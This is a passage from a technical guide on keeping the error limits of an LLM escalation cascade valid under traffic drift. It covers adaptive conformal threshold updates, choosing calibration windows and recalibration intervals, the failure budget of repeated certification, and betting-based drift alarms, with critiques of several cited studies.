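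The average also doesn't show the error rate for particular groups of users. At the original threshold, the accepted-error rate is 1.5% on routine messages and 6% on hard ones. The operator could run a separate update for each group, but each update would use only that group's outcomes. If the operator samples 300 messages a day from all traffic, about 60 are hard, so collecting 10,000 outcomes from that group would take 167 days.

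The bound also does not depend on how good the underlying method is. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) weights past prompts by their similarity to the current one, computes a threshold from the weighted scores, and updates the level as ACI does. The paper proves that the long-run bound is the same for every choice of weights. It tests several online methods on streams of real model outputs, using a small Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions and GPT-2 to continue prompts that can lead to toxic text. All the methods reached their long-run targets, so this measure could not show which was best.

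### Updating an escalation threshold

A cascade with a confidence threshold λ accepts an answer if its confidence is at least λ. A higher threshold is therefore stricter, and the update must raise λ after an error:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(errₜ − α).

Here errₜ is 1 if the cascade accepted a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and α is the limit on the accepted-error rate. With α = 0.03 and γ = 0.02, accepting a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0194, and any other known outcome lowers it by 0.0006.

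The signs are the reverse of those in the ACI formula because a lower αₜ is stricter but a lower λ is more lenient. Using the ACI formula without reversing the signs loosens the threshold after every error.

Escalated messages again count as errₜ = 0 and need no label, so a random sample of 300 messages a day gives 300 outcomes but requires only about 198 checks. The sample then reaches 10,000 outcomes in 33 days instead of 50.

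The threshold should not change after a message outside the sample. If the operator treated unchecked answers as correct, all 10,000 messages a day would count as outcomes, but errors could appear only among the 300 sampled. Loosening and tightening would balance only at 300 observed errors a day, which would require every sampled answer to be accepted and wrong. In practice, the updates would loosen the threshold until the cascade accepted everything.

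The half of the ACI proof that gives an upper bound on errors still applies. When λ rises above 1, the highest possible confidence, the cascade accepts nothing, so λ falls again. The number of wrong accepted answers in the sample can therefore exceed 3% of the sample size by at most (1 + γ − λ₁)/γ, where λ₁ is the starting threshold. If λ₁ is 0.8, that is 11 extra errors. After a week and 2,100 sampled messages, the sample's accepted-error rate is at most (63 + 11)/2,100 = 3.5%. The bound applies only to the sampled messages, and the rate on all traffic can differ because of sampling error.

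The other half fails because accepting everything doesn't guarantee an error. During a long period of easy traffic, λ could fall far below zero, and it would then take many errors before λ had any effect again. The operator can prevent this by never letting λ go below zero, which keeps the upper bound intact because it only ever makes the threshold stricter. Capping λ at the highest score in use is riskier, because the cascade may then keep accepting answers with that score however often they are wrong.

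The step also has to suit the confidence scale. If most answers have a confidence between 0.95 and 1, a single error moves the threshold across nearly 40% of that range. ACI avoids this by adjusting a level instead of a raw score, so a given step always covers the same share of the calibration scores.

This update controls the accepted-error rate but not selective error. When half the messages are hard, the cascade accepts 5,250 answers a day at its old threshold, and 375 of them are wrong. If the update tightens the threshold until 300 accepted answers are wrong, the accepted-error rate is exactly 3% of traffic. But the cascade then accepts fewer than 5,250 answers, so its selective error is above 300/5,250 = 5.7%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

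The operator could instead update only on checked accepted answers, with α = 0.05. But if a run of errors pushed λ above the highest confidence score, the cascade would accept no more answers, so there would be none to check and λ would stay where it was. To resume updates, the operator would need labels for escalated messages, for example from the shadow scoring described earlier.

### Decaying steps, several step sizes and forecasts

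With a fixed step size, the threshold never settles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) study an update that moves the score threshold directly in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*. They prove that even with independent data from one distribution and a fixed model, the threshold infinitely often reaches values where coverage is 0% and values where it is 100%. The theorem doesn't give the frequency of these extremes, and they could be very rare with a small step.

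They shrink the step over time, in proportion to t^(−1/2−ε) for some small ε. On stable data, the threshold then converges to the correct value, so coverage approaches the target in each round as well as on average. However, the worst-case bound is weaker. For scores between 0 and 1, a fixed step of 0.02 keeps average coverage within 0.51 percentage points of the target after 10,000 outcomes. With steps of t^(−0.6), the bound is 5.0 points.

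By then, the decaying step has also shrunk to 0.004, so the threshold would respond slowly to a new drift. Angelopoulos and colleagues let the operator reset the step to a larger value when the traffic seems to have changed, but the operator still needs a way to recognise a change. The long-run guarantee holds as long as resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast.

Two other methods run several updates in parallel, so the operator doesn't have to choose one step size. The follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), introduces DtACI, which runs copies of ACI with different step sizes and gives more weight to those whose levels have recently performed well. Copies with large steps gain weight during a sudden change and lose it when the traffic settles. In most of Opoku and Banahene's settings, DtACI did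 at least as well as their similarity-weighted rule.

SAOCP, from Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023), keeps starting new copies with limited lifetimes, so some active copies have seen only recent data. Its main guarantee concerns regret, the extra loss over a given stretch of time compared with the best fixed threshold for that stretch. This addresses bad stretches more directly than a long-run average does, but a stretch with low regret can still exceed the error limit.

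*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) adjusts the threshold with a feedback control system, like the one in a thermostat. The basic update responds to the latest error. An added integral term responds to the running total of past errors and corrects the threshold strongly once that total becomes too large. This gives long-run coverage even when the scores have no upper limit.

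They also add a forecasting term, a second model that predicts where the threshold should be next. Unlike the other updates, it can adjust the threshold before any errors occur. In a cascade where hard messages surge every Monday, it could tighten the threshold that morning.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal PID control on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's prediction intervals contained the true number twice. The intervals from conformal PID control contained it seven times, because the second model had learned from forecasting errors in other states. The long-run guarantee holds however poor the second model is, so an operator has to test separately whether its forecasts help. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect large gains only when the original model's errors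 follow a predictable pattern.

### ACI on transfers between datasets

Kotte tested ACI on abrupt changes of dataset in a revised version of the paper on certifying language-model outputs. For named-entity extraction, Kotte calibrated the models' thresholds on news text and then used them on social media or Wikipedia. For question answering, Kotte calibrated them on trivia questions and then used them on search queries. The tests covered 16 combinations of model and dataset change, with a 10% limit on the average error of released answers.

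The static threshold exceeded the limit on 14 of the 16 transfers, as did ACI at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. In both cases, the exceptions were runs that released almost no answers. Kotte also tried an anytime-valid monitor, whose error certificates hold simultaneously at all times with a stated probability. It had no violations on the 16 transfers, but only because it certified no threshold and withheld essentially every answer.

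The limit was very hard for these models to meet. Their average error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so by the escalation floor described earlier, any valid method had to withhold at least a third of the answers on the easiest transfer and over 80% on the hardest. Yet ACI withheld 10% or less in eight of the 16 runs.

The printed update explains this odd result. Kotte's formula is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − effₜ),

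where effₜ is the error of a released answer, or 0 if the system withholds it. The system releases an answer when its score is at least λ. An error therefore lowers the threshold and lets *more* answers through, while a withheld answer raises it. The main text describes the same direction in words, and a theorem in the appendix repeats the formula for what it calls the "implemented update".

With this sign, the update drives λ towards the ends of its permitted range. If released answers have an error above 10%, λ falls until the system releases nearly everything. If the system withholds most answers, λ rises until the system withholds all of them. Kotte's proof that the average of effₜ stays near α assumes that λ never reaches those ends.

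The reported numbers also fit the reversed sign. When the smallest Qwen model moved from news to social media, ACI withheld 1% of the answers, and the released ones had an average error of 53%. If withheld answers count as zero error, the error over the whole stream was about 52%. With the correct sign, a step of 0.01 and 1,287 texts, this error could have been at most about 18%, unless nearly all the answers had tied for the highest score. At the largest step size, the 16 runs withheld 26% of answers on average, but a working update would have had to withhold at least 46%. Because the sign may be reversed, the 14 violations are very weak evidence about ACI. Kotte's code, which is promised for later release, would settle the question.

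An earlier version of the paper has the correct sign and a much better result, with violations falling from 10 of 14 transfers to 3. But its algorithm updates on the model's error for every input, including those whose answers the system withholds, and the threshold cannot affect that error. When the error averages more than 10%, λ keeps rising until the system releases nothing. In 10 of the 11 successful runs, the reported error was 0.00, as we would expect if the system had withheld almost everything.

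This also casts doubt on Kotte's more encouraging result for gradual drift. On datasets split in their original order, such as news articles by date, the static threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases (60%) and ACI in only one (4%). Both versions of the paper report these percentages. If they come from the earlier algorithm, the results for gradual and abrupt drift differ partly because they used different updates. Counting violations is also a limited measure, because a system that releases nothing would have none.

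Kotte's broader conclusion, that ACI cannot restore a limit on selective error in these transfers, is probably still right, because arithmetic supports it independently of the experiment. A correct update would hold the error over the whole stream near 10%. As Kotte points out, selective error is the whole-stream error divided by the share of answers released, so it is above 10% whenever the system withholds anything. On the easiest transfer, the system could release at most 70% of answers, so the selective error would be at least 14%.

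### Feedback only on released answers

According to Kotte, ACI also fails because it learns only from the answers it releases. Suppose a procedure guarantees, with some stated probability, that the error rate among its released answers will never exceed α, however the data change. An adversary can wait for the first released answer and make it wrong, which immediately puts the error rate at 100%. The procedure can meet its guarantee against every such adversary only if it never releases an answer.

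The proof never uses the restriction on feedback, so feedback on every answer, released or not, would not solve the problem, although Kotte presents it as the solution. Even with feedback on every withheld answer, a procedure would have to release its first answer before that answer was checked, and the adversary could make it wrong. Kotte's monitor avoids the problem by guaranteeing something different. For each threshold, it bounds the average *expected* error of all past answers that score above that threshold, including those it withheld. That bound could hold even if most of the released answers were wrong, for example when traffic was easy until the first release and hard afterwards.

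Feedback on withheld answers still helps in practice, because without it the system has to show users doubtful answers to measure how often they are wrong. In a cascade, shadow scoring can supply this feedback before the operator loosens the threshold.

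## Choosing the recalibration interval and the calibration window

The operator can recompute the threshold from time to time on recent labelled traffic instead of adjusting it after every checked answer. This requires choosing a recalibration interval, which is the time between computations, and a calibration window, which is the stretch of labelled traffic that each computation uses. The two choices are separate, so a service could recalibrate every day on the last four weeks of labels, or once a month on the last three days.

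Computing power hardly limits the interval, because finding a threshold only means sorting a few thousand scores. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) describes a cascade for database records that also refits a calibration model at each update, yet an update still takes orders of magnitude less computation than the large-model calls in a single batch. The system updates whenever its labelled sample has doubled. The running example starts with 1,000 labels and adds 198 a day, so its updates would come after 5, 15, 35 and 76 days. This schedule suits stable traffic, where each new label adds less than the one before. Under drift, the gaps between updates grow while the old labels go out of date.

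The supply of new labels and the staff time needed for review limit how short the recalibration interval can usefully be. With a seven-day window, calibrations on consecutive days share six-sevenths of their labels, so the second adds little. Before each change, someone should replay recent traffic to see how the new threshold would affect the acceptance rate and cost. The service has to record which threshold applied to each message and be able to restore the previous one.

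Frequent recalibration has another drawback if the operator audits only accepted answers. When a few chance errors tighten the threshold, the operator no longer labels messages that fall between the old and new thresholds, so later recalibrations have no recent evidence for loosening it. Frequent, noisy updates can then make the threshold stricter and stricter. Shadow scoring a sample of escalated messages prevents this.

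### A rule of thumb for the window

A longer window contains more labels, but some of them are older. The calculation below weighs the number of labels against their age for the running example. It is a rough guide, not a published guarantee.

Suppose selective error rises by d a day and the operator checks m accepted answers a day. The labels from the last W days are on average W/2 days old, so they underestimate today's error by dW/2. The estimate also has a standard error of √(v/(mW)), where v is the error rate times 1 minus the error rate. The sum of the two,

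dW/2 + √(v/(mW)),

is smallest when

W = (√(v/m)/d)^(2/3).

With 198 checks a day and v = 0.035, the best window is 5.6 days if selective error rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and 26 days if it rises by 0.01 points a day. In the running example, the first drift, from 20% to 50% hard messages, adds 3.5 points to selective error. That is 0.1 points a day if the drift takes five weeks, or about 0.01 if it takes a year.

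Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, derive the same powers for a general average that drifts by a bounded amount per period. The best window length is proportional to the drift to the power −2/3, and the error is proportional to the cube root of the drift, so drift that is ten times faster only about doubles the error. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels a day, compared with four times as many on stable traffic.

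The operator rarely knows d, so the table shows how a wrong guess affects the sum of staleness and standard error, in percentage points.

| Window | Drift of 0.1 points a day | Drift of 0.01 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 14 days | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| 28 days | 1.65 | 0.39 |

A calibration window that is too long when traffic drifts quickly does more damage than one that is too short when traffic drifts slowly. One or two weeks is a reasonable starting point for this service.

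### Adding the interval

A threshold becomes more out of date until the operator recomputes it. A recalibration interval of I days adds dI/2 to the error on average and dI by the end of the interval. Neither term depends on W, so the best window is the same for any interval. The next table, again in percentage points, uses the best window (5.6 or 26 days) for each speed of drift.

| Recalibration | Fast drift (0.1 a day), average | Fast drift, end of interval | Slow drift (0.01 a day), average | Slow drift, end of interval |
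|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weekly | 1.19 | 1.54 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Monthly (30 days) | 2.34 | 3.84 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The service's selective error is 3.6% and its limit is 5%, a margin of about 1.4 points. Under slow drift, even monthly recalibration keeps the error within that margin. Under fast drift, the error reaches the limit in two weeks, so a monthly schedule would leave the service over its limit for about half of each month. Weekly recalibration is just about adequate, and daily recalibration lowers the error by a further 0.3 points on average. If the checkers take two days to return a label, that adds 0.2 points to the error under fast drift, whatever the schedule.

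If selective error is falling, an old threshold is too strict. The service then pays for unnecessary escalations but still meets its error target.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes steady drift, but in the second drift, selective error jumps from 3.6% to 9.1% overnight. The window's error estimate passes 5% only when a quarter of its labels date from after the jump. That takes 1.4 days with a 5.6-day window and 6.5 days with a 26-day window, and during that time users receive 600 wrong accepted answers a day.

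Recurring patterns cause a different problem. If hard messages surge every Monday, a threshold computed on Sunday from a three-day window uses no Monday data. A window of whole weeks avoids this, and under fast drift, lengthening the window from 5.6 to 7 days adds only 0.01 points to the error. A whole-week window still produces an average threshold that is too loose on Mondays and too strict on other days, so a service with strong weekly patterns may need a separate threshold for Mondays.

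Estimating d from the audits is slow. A straight line fitted to daily error rates would need about 20 days of data to distinguish a drift of 0.1 points a day from no drift by two standard errors. By then, selective error would have risen by two points. A drift of 0.01 points a day would take about 95 days to detect.

Han, Huang and Wang compare windows with each other instead of estimating d. Their method compares each candidate window's average with that of every shorter window, and attributes a difference to drift only if the difference exceeds the two windows' combined noise allowances. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of apparent drift and noise allowance. They prove that the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible window's, even though the method requires no prior knowledge of the drift. After an abrupt change, it performs about as well as it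 would if the date of the change were known.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024), by the same three authors, applies the method to conformal thresholds. The guarantee applies to the calibration data the operator has at a given time, not to a long-run average.

The allowances in the proof are too cautious for a service with few labels. With 28 days of audits and a 10% failure probability, the combined allowance is 5.9 points. One week after the second drift begins, the 7-day average is 9.1% and the 28-day average is 5.0%. This 4.1-point gap is smaller than the allowance, so the method would treat it as noise. An operator could set smaller allowances by testing them on past traffic, but would lose the formal guarantee.

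### What PromptShift-CRC found about windows

PromptShift-CRC uses the similarity weights and online update described earlier, and falls back on the most recent prompts when no past prompts are similar. Opoku and Banahene compared it with ordinary rolling windows, with and without the online update, at a coverage target of 90%.

The first tests used five kinds of synthetic stream, each with 30 random seeds. Each stream had three abrupt changes, and in some periods it alternated between two types of traffic every 50 to 80 steps.

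| Method | Coverage | Miss rate in the 150 steps after a change | Highest miss rate over 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static threshold | 33.4% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| Rolling window | 85.4% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| Short rolling window with online update | 90.1% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.1% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| PromptShift-CRC without online update | 87.9% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| DtACI | 90.9% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

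The plain rolling window recalibrated at every step, the shortest possible interval, but after a change it still missed three times as often as intended because its labels were out of date. Changing the interval can't fix that. The online update corrected most of the problem by reacting to the misses. The 33.4% for the static threshold mainly reflects how severe the synthetic changes were and doesn't indicate how the threshold would perform on real traffic.

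Static thresholds did much better on real model outputs. The GPT-2 test used 4,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. Opoku and Banahene grouped the openings into four blocks by toxicity and tried all 24 orders of the blocks. In the mildest block, 90% of continuations scored below 0.004, compared with 0.583 in the most toxic, so the right threshold varied widely. The static threshold still reached 86.7% coverage, with a miss rate of 14.4% after changes. The rolling window had 90.1% coverage and a miss rate of 11.4%, and PromptShift-CRC had 90.0% and 9.5%.

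With the online update, the best of five calibration windows was the shortest on the synthetic streams and the longest on RealToxicityPrompts. The post-change miss rate differed between the best and worst windows by 2.7 points on the synthetic streams and 1.4 points on RealToxicityPrompts. The synthetic windows ranged from 32 to 512 labels, or four hours to 2.6 days of audits in the running example. Short windows suited streams whose traffic could change every 50 steps, but few services collect labels that fast relative to their drift.

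PromptShift-CRC ranked in the middle of six options, with average ranks between 3.0 and 3.9. Opoku and Banahene also tested it against a window chosen using only the other kinds of stream, since an operator would have only past experience to go on. PromptShift-CRC had a lower miss rate than the chosen window in four of five cases, by up to 0.5 points. Its advantage is therefore that it protects against a badly chosen window.

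The similarity weights contributed very little. With equally strict thresholds, PromptShift-CRC stayed within 0.55 points of the rolling windows after a change. On RealToxicityPrompts, the weights were nearly equal, with an effective sample size of 727 out of 768. Making them more selective brought no consistent gain, even when the same types of prompt recurred and the window still contained earlier examples. Prompts on the same topic apparently differ too much in risk for the weights to help.

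Traffic can change a lot without affecting the threshold, as it did on MMLU. The small Qwen model's median risk, measured as 1 minus the probability of the correct answer, ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across four subject categories. But the 90th percentile, which sets the threshold, stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, so the static threshold did as well as any of the others. The model was also too weak for the target, and at the chosen cut-off the system would have intervened on at least 99.9% of questions. Before setting up frequent recalibration, an operator can compute the threshold separately on several past periods and see whether it moves.

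### Restarting after a detected change

The calibration window can also grow while traffic is stable and shrink after a change. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) analyse one such method, DriftOCP, in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*.

1. Keep the threshold fixed for a round of observations. The first round has 3 observations, and each later one is three times as long as the one before.
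2. After each observation, examine every stretch of the current round that ends there. Take the difference between the actual and expected number of misses, and divide it by the square root of the stretch's length.
3. If any of these values exceeds an alarm level, go back to a round of 3 observations, keeping the old threshold for that round.
4. If the round ends without an alarm, compute the next threshold from that round alone.

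Every stretch must be checked because too many misses in one period can be offset by too few in another. At 198 checks a day, the sixth round would last 3.7 days, the seventh 11 and the eighth 33. Unlike the doubling schedule for database cascades, this schedule drops old labels and returns to short intervals after an alarm.

Liang and colleagues measure performance by training-conditional regret. At each observation, they take the absolute gap between the target coverage and the current threshold's true coverage given the data so far, and then sum the expected gaps. Because the gaps are absolute, high coverage in one period cannot offset low coverage in another, whereas it can under ACI's long-run guarantee.

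For T observations with N abrupt changes, they prove that the average gap is on the order of √((N + 1)/T), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 checked answers (about 50 days of audits), this gives a gap of one percentage point with no changes and two points with three changes. Under gradual drift, the gap grows as the cube root of the drift per observation, the same power as in the rule of thumb. They also prove that no method working from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

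The proof requires independent observations, a scoring function trained on separate data and a label after every prediction. It also uses a very high alarm level, 24√ln(4τ), for a round that starts at observation τ. If τ is 1,000, the level is 69. At that level, the alarm would take about 1.6 million checked answers, or 22 years of audits, to detect a 5.5-point rise in the miss rate like the one in the second drift. The theorem supports the design of restarting with a short window, but an operator needs a far more sensitive alarm.

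### Tests of regular recalibration

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested regular recalibration with the running example's limit of at most 5% errors among accepted answers. They used Laya, a small open model that chooses among options supplied by the caller, to pick one of five intents for each request. Reviewers labelled every escalated request and 5% of the accepted ones. Each stream had 9,000 requests and one abrupt or gradual change. For the 500-request windows after the change, the table gives the share with a true selective error above 5%, averaged over 60 streams.

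| Method | New topics | Swapped labels | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 94% | 96% | 3% |
| ACI | 94% | 95% | 3% |
| Retrain the model every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 26% |
| Recompute the threshold every 500 requests | 37% | 21% | 0% |

Recomputing the threshold with Learn then Test worked much better than retraining the model on a schedule. In the new-language test, the model had lost no accuracy, and scheduled retraining exceeded the limit more often than changing nothing. But recomputation still exceeded the limit in a fifth to a third of the windows after a harmful change. It also needed many more human reviews, 302 per 1,000 requests with new topics and 572 with swapped labels. A cascade that escalates messages to a large model would not have the labels from those reviews. Brom and Weigang also classify this result as exploratory, because their preregistered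 comparison was between two methods that retrain the model.

*ConsRoute* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates its thresholds even more often. Its router sends each query to a model on the user's device, on a nearby server or in the cloud. It sorts queries into clusters and gives each cluster its own thresholds, chosen to maximise accuracy minus penalties for delay and cost. The paper compares fixed thresholds with thresholds updated after every 200 queries, using a stream from RouterBench, a collection of queries from eight datasets. Accuracy declined slightly with the fixed thresholds but recovered and stayed higher with the updated ones.

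Qiao and colleagues show this result in a chart without stating the size of the gain. Chance could account for some of the gain, since accuracy measured over a window of 200 queries has a standard error of 2.5 points if accuracy is 85%. The chart also doesn't show whether the updated version sent more queries to the expensive models. *ConsRoute* keeps all past observations when it updates, so it combines a very short interval with a window that only grows. It has no error limit, and it needs feedback after each query on whether the answer was right.

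Short windows can also make a threshold worse. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) recomputed an enforcement threshold on only the latest two to seven time steps, leaving the model unchanged. When a missed case counted 25 times as much as a false alarm, windows of three to seven steps did significantly worse than the original threshold, which used a much longer history. None of the windows matched the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

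### Events that call for immediate recalibration

Some changes are known in advance, so the operator can respond without waiting for the next scheduled recalibration or for an audit to find errors. The right response depends on which old labels are still valid.

| Event | What remains valid | What to do before release |
|---|---|---|
| New small model, prompt or sampling settings | Recent messages and their correct answers | Run the new version on those messages and compute a new threshold |
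| Merged or redefined request types | The messages, but not all their labels | Relabel the affected messages and compute a new threshold |
| New product, language or group of customers | Labels for the existing traffic only | Escalate the new traffic until enough labels arrive |
| New large model | The small model's threshold | Measure end-to-end error and recheck any labels that rely on the large model |

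Old labels are especially valuable when a new small model is introduced. Running the model on 2,000 labelled messages costs 2,000 units, less than 5% of one day's bill, and needs no further human checks. But the labels must give the correct request type for each message, not just whether the old model was right, and the messages must come from all traffic, because the new model may be confident about messages that the old one escalated. Without such a set, escalating everything until new labels arrive would add 66,000 units a day.

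An accuracy test before release is not enough, because it can miss a loss of coverage. *Continual Calibration* (2026) found that when language models are fine-tuned on one task after another, coverage under an old threshold can collapse before accuracy does. Setting a new threshold for each task can restore coverage without changing the model.

The new threshold must also come from the new model's scores. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested this by replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% when the system calibrated after the replacement, but rose to 15.4% when it calibrated on the old model before replacing it. With another pair of models, calibrating before the replacement added only 0.6 percentage points, probably because their scores were on similar scales.

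Changes in the traffic are harder to use as a trigger for recalibration. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on controlling the tool calls of language models, suggests measuring the shift in the data and recalibrating when it nears the size at which a frozen threshold exceeds its limit. This avoids needless recalibration, but the operator has to know that size beforehand. Larger shifts also don't always bring more errors. In Opoku and Banahene's GPT-2 test, the 10% of prompts least similar to past ones had a miss rate 4.4 points lower than the rest.

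### Repeated certification uses up the error allowance

The 10% failure chance of fixed-sequence testing at δ = 0.1 applies to a single calibration. An operator who certifies a new threshold every week takes that risk 52 times a year. If the weeks are independent and each carries the full 10% risk, the chance of certifying at least one unsafe threshold in the year is 99.6%, and the expected number is about five.

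To keep the risk for the whole year at 10%, the operator can divide δ by 52, which gives 0.19% per week. This works even if successive windows share labels, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. However, the smaller δ makes the test much harder to pass. With a week's 1,386 audited answers and the 5% limit, a threshold passes with up to 58 errors when δ is 10%, but only up to 46 when δ is 0.19%. The current threshold has a true selective error of 3.6%, so it would produce about 50 errors in an average week. It would pass in about 88% of weeks with δ at 10% and about 29% with δ at 0.19%.

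A longer window makes up for the stricter test. With four weeks of audits, the current threshold would pass at the stricter level about 98% of the time. But under fast drift, the estimate from those labels would be 1.4 points below the actual selective error, and that gap is about the service's entire margin. The confidence bound covers only sampling error, so the operator has to allow for drift separately.

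Retesting after a failure also uses up the allowance. Suppose a threshold's selective error is just above 5%, and the operator tests it on new labels each week until it passes. The threshold has about a 9% chance of passing each test, so it would pass within seven weeks almost half the time.

The operator could instead keep δ at 0.1 and promise only that *each* threshold has at most a 10% chance of being unsafe. That promise is valid, but it does not give users 90% confidence in the whole year. The problem does not arise if the operator uses conformal risk control to enforce the 3% limit on the accepted-error rate, because that method bounds an average and has no separate failure probability to divide. If each week's traffic resembles its calibration window, the expected error rate is at most 3% every week, and therefore also on average over the year, however often the operator recalibrates.

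## Drift alarms and error certificates that can be read at any time

Repeated testing also affects alarms, because the more often the operator checks an ordinary statistical test, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a confidence bound meant to fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they computed it once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly passed 10%. Testing by betting avoids this problem because its error guarantees are anytime-valid, meaning they hold however often the operator checks.

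### Testing by betting

Suppose the operator of the running example wants an alarm when selective error exceeds 5%. The operator bets against the hypothesis that it is at most 5%, starting with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each checked answer, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(err − 0.05),

where err is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ is a stake chosen before the check. With λ = 0.86, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.82 and a right one by 0.957.

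If exactly 5% of accepted answers are wrong, gains and losses cancel on average. If fewer are wrong, the wealth tends to shrink. No choice of stakes can therefore make the wealth grow on average while the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth, which starts at 1, *ever* reaches c is then at most 1/c. For example, suppose the operator stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, the average final wealth would be more than 1, which is impossible because the average can't exceed the starting wealth. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the hypothesis is true.

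The stakes affect only the speed of detection. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses the Kelly criterion from finance to choose them, which maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. For high alarm levels, the criterion also gives the shortest expected time to an alarm.

The same method has three uses in a cascade, depending on the hypothesis the operator bets against.

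| Use | Hypothesis to bet against | What high wealth indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Change alarm | Old and new traffic are exchangeable | The traffic has changed, perhaps harmlessly |
| Error alarm | Selective error is at most 5% | Selective error has exceeded 5% |
| Certificate | Selective error is at least 5% | Selective error is below 5% |

An error alarm stays silent while its wealth is low, which can happen because the cascade makes few errors or because too few answers have been checked. Silence therefore doesn't certify that the error rate is low.

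### Alarms for any change in the traffic

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, bet against exchangeability with conformal test martingales. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current one.)

1. Compute a score for each new observation, such as the difference between the correct value and the model's prediction.
2. Find the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, breaking ties at random. This share is the conformal p-value.
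3. Bet on whether the next p-value will be high or low. Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy can expect to win.

The Simple Jumper strategy splits its wealth among three accounts: one for betting on low p-values, one for betting on high p-values, and one that is not bet. At each step, it pools 1% of the money and divides it equally among the accounts, so that it can switch bets later.

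They tested this by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then switching to red ones. The alarm went off when the wealth reached 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The median delay after the switch was 55 wines for a neural network and 156 for a support vector model. Ignoring the direction of the support vector model's errors raised its delay to 720. The shortest delay, 29 wines, came from scoring each wine by its distance to the nearest training example, which doesn't use the actual quality ratings.

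These alarms are slow to detect drift after a long quiet period. The Simple Jumper keeps betting even when nothing has changed, and in simulations without drift its value fell by a factor of about 50 every 1,000 observations. It would have to recover that loss before reaching the alarm level of 100. Two standard procedures solve this by measuring growth since an earlier time. CUSUM uses the largest growth since any past moment, and Shiryaev–Roberts sums the growth since every past moment. With either procedure and an alarm level of c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c observations.

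Vovk and colleagues build two retraining schedules from these procedures. Both run three martingales, each with a different third of the training data held out, and retrain early if two of the three reach 100.

The *variable schedule* retrains the model only when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach the model's target lifespan. In simulations without drift and with a target of a million observations, a single statistic raised an alarm after 1.125 million observations on average, but half of the alarms came before 0.32 million or after 1.56 million. The *fixed schedule* sets the retraining date in advance and brings it forward only if two of the three CUSUM statistics reach 400,000, a level found by simulation. Its total chance of a false alarm over the million observations is at most 3%. A cascade can use either schedule to recompute its threshold instead of retraining the model.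 The fixed schedule suits a service whose staff have to review each new threshold.

In the running example, collecting a million observations would take 100 days if the score needs no labels, but almost 14 years if it does, at 198 audit checks a day. Unlabelled scores therefore accumulate much faster, but like the escalation rate, they would reveal only the first drift (more hard messages), not the second (more errors on routine messages).

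Regular patterns such as a Monday surge also break exchangeability. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding observations in shuffled batches, so that their order within a batch doesn't matter. Week-long batches would hide the Monday pattern but could delay an alarm by up to a week.

Many simpler alarms compare a window of recent scores with a fixed reference. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested one such alarm on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The alarm used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with the alarm level set by simulation. Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source.

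There was eventually an alarm on all 800 streams, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, the alarm came before the change, or there was also an alarm on a control stream with no change. With a window of 100 prompts, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. False-alarm rates on the control streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the four classifiers. One classifier's rate rose 5.4-fold on harmless traffic from several domains, so an operator should set the alarm level using traffic as varied as the service's own.

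The new prompts were mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. As Leong acknowledges, the test measures how well the alarm detects a change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy.

The signal an alarm monitors also affects which shifts it catches. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitors language models that pick one answer from a fixed list, as the small model in the running example does. One of its alarms compares the label frequencies in the model's last 50 predictions with the usual frequencies. It caught 95% to 99% of shifts in class frequencies that alarms based on confidence or input content missed. This alarm doesn't require correct answers for comparison, so an operator could use it to detect the shift when a product recall triples refund requests.

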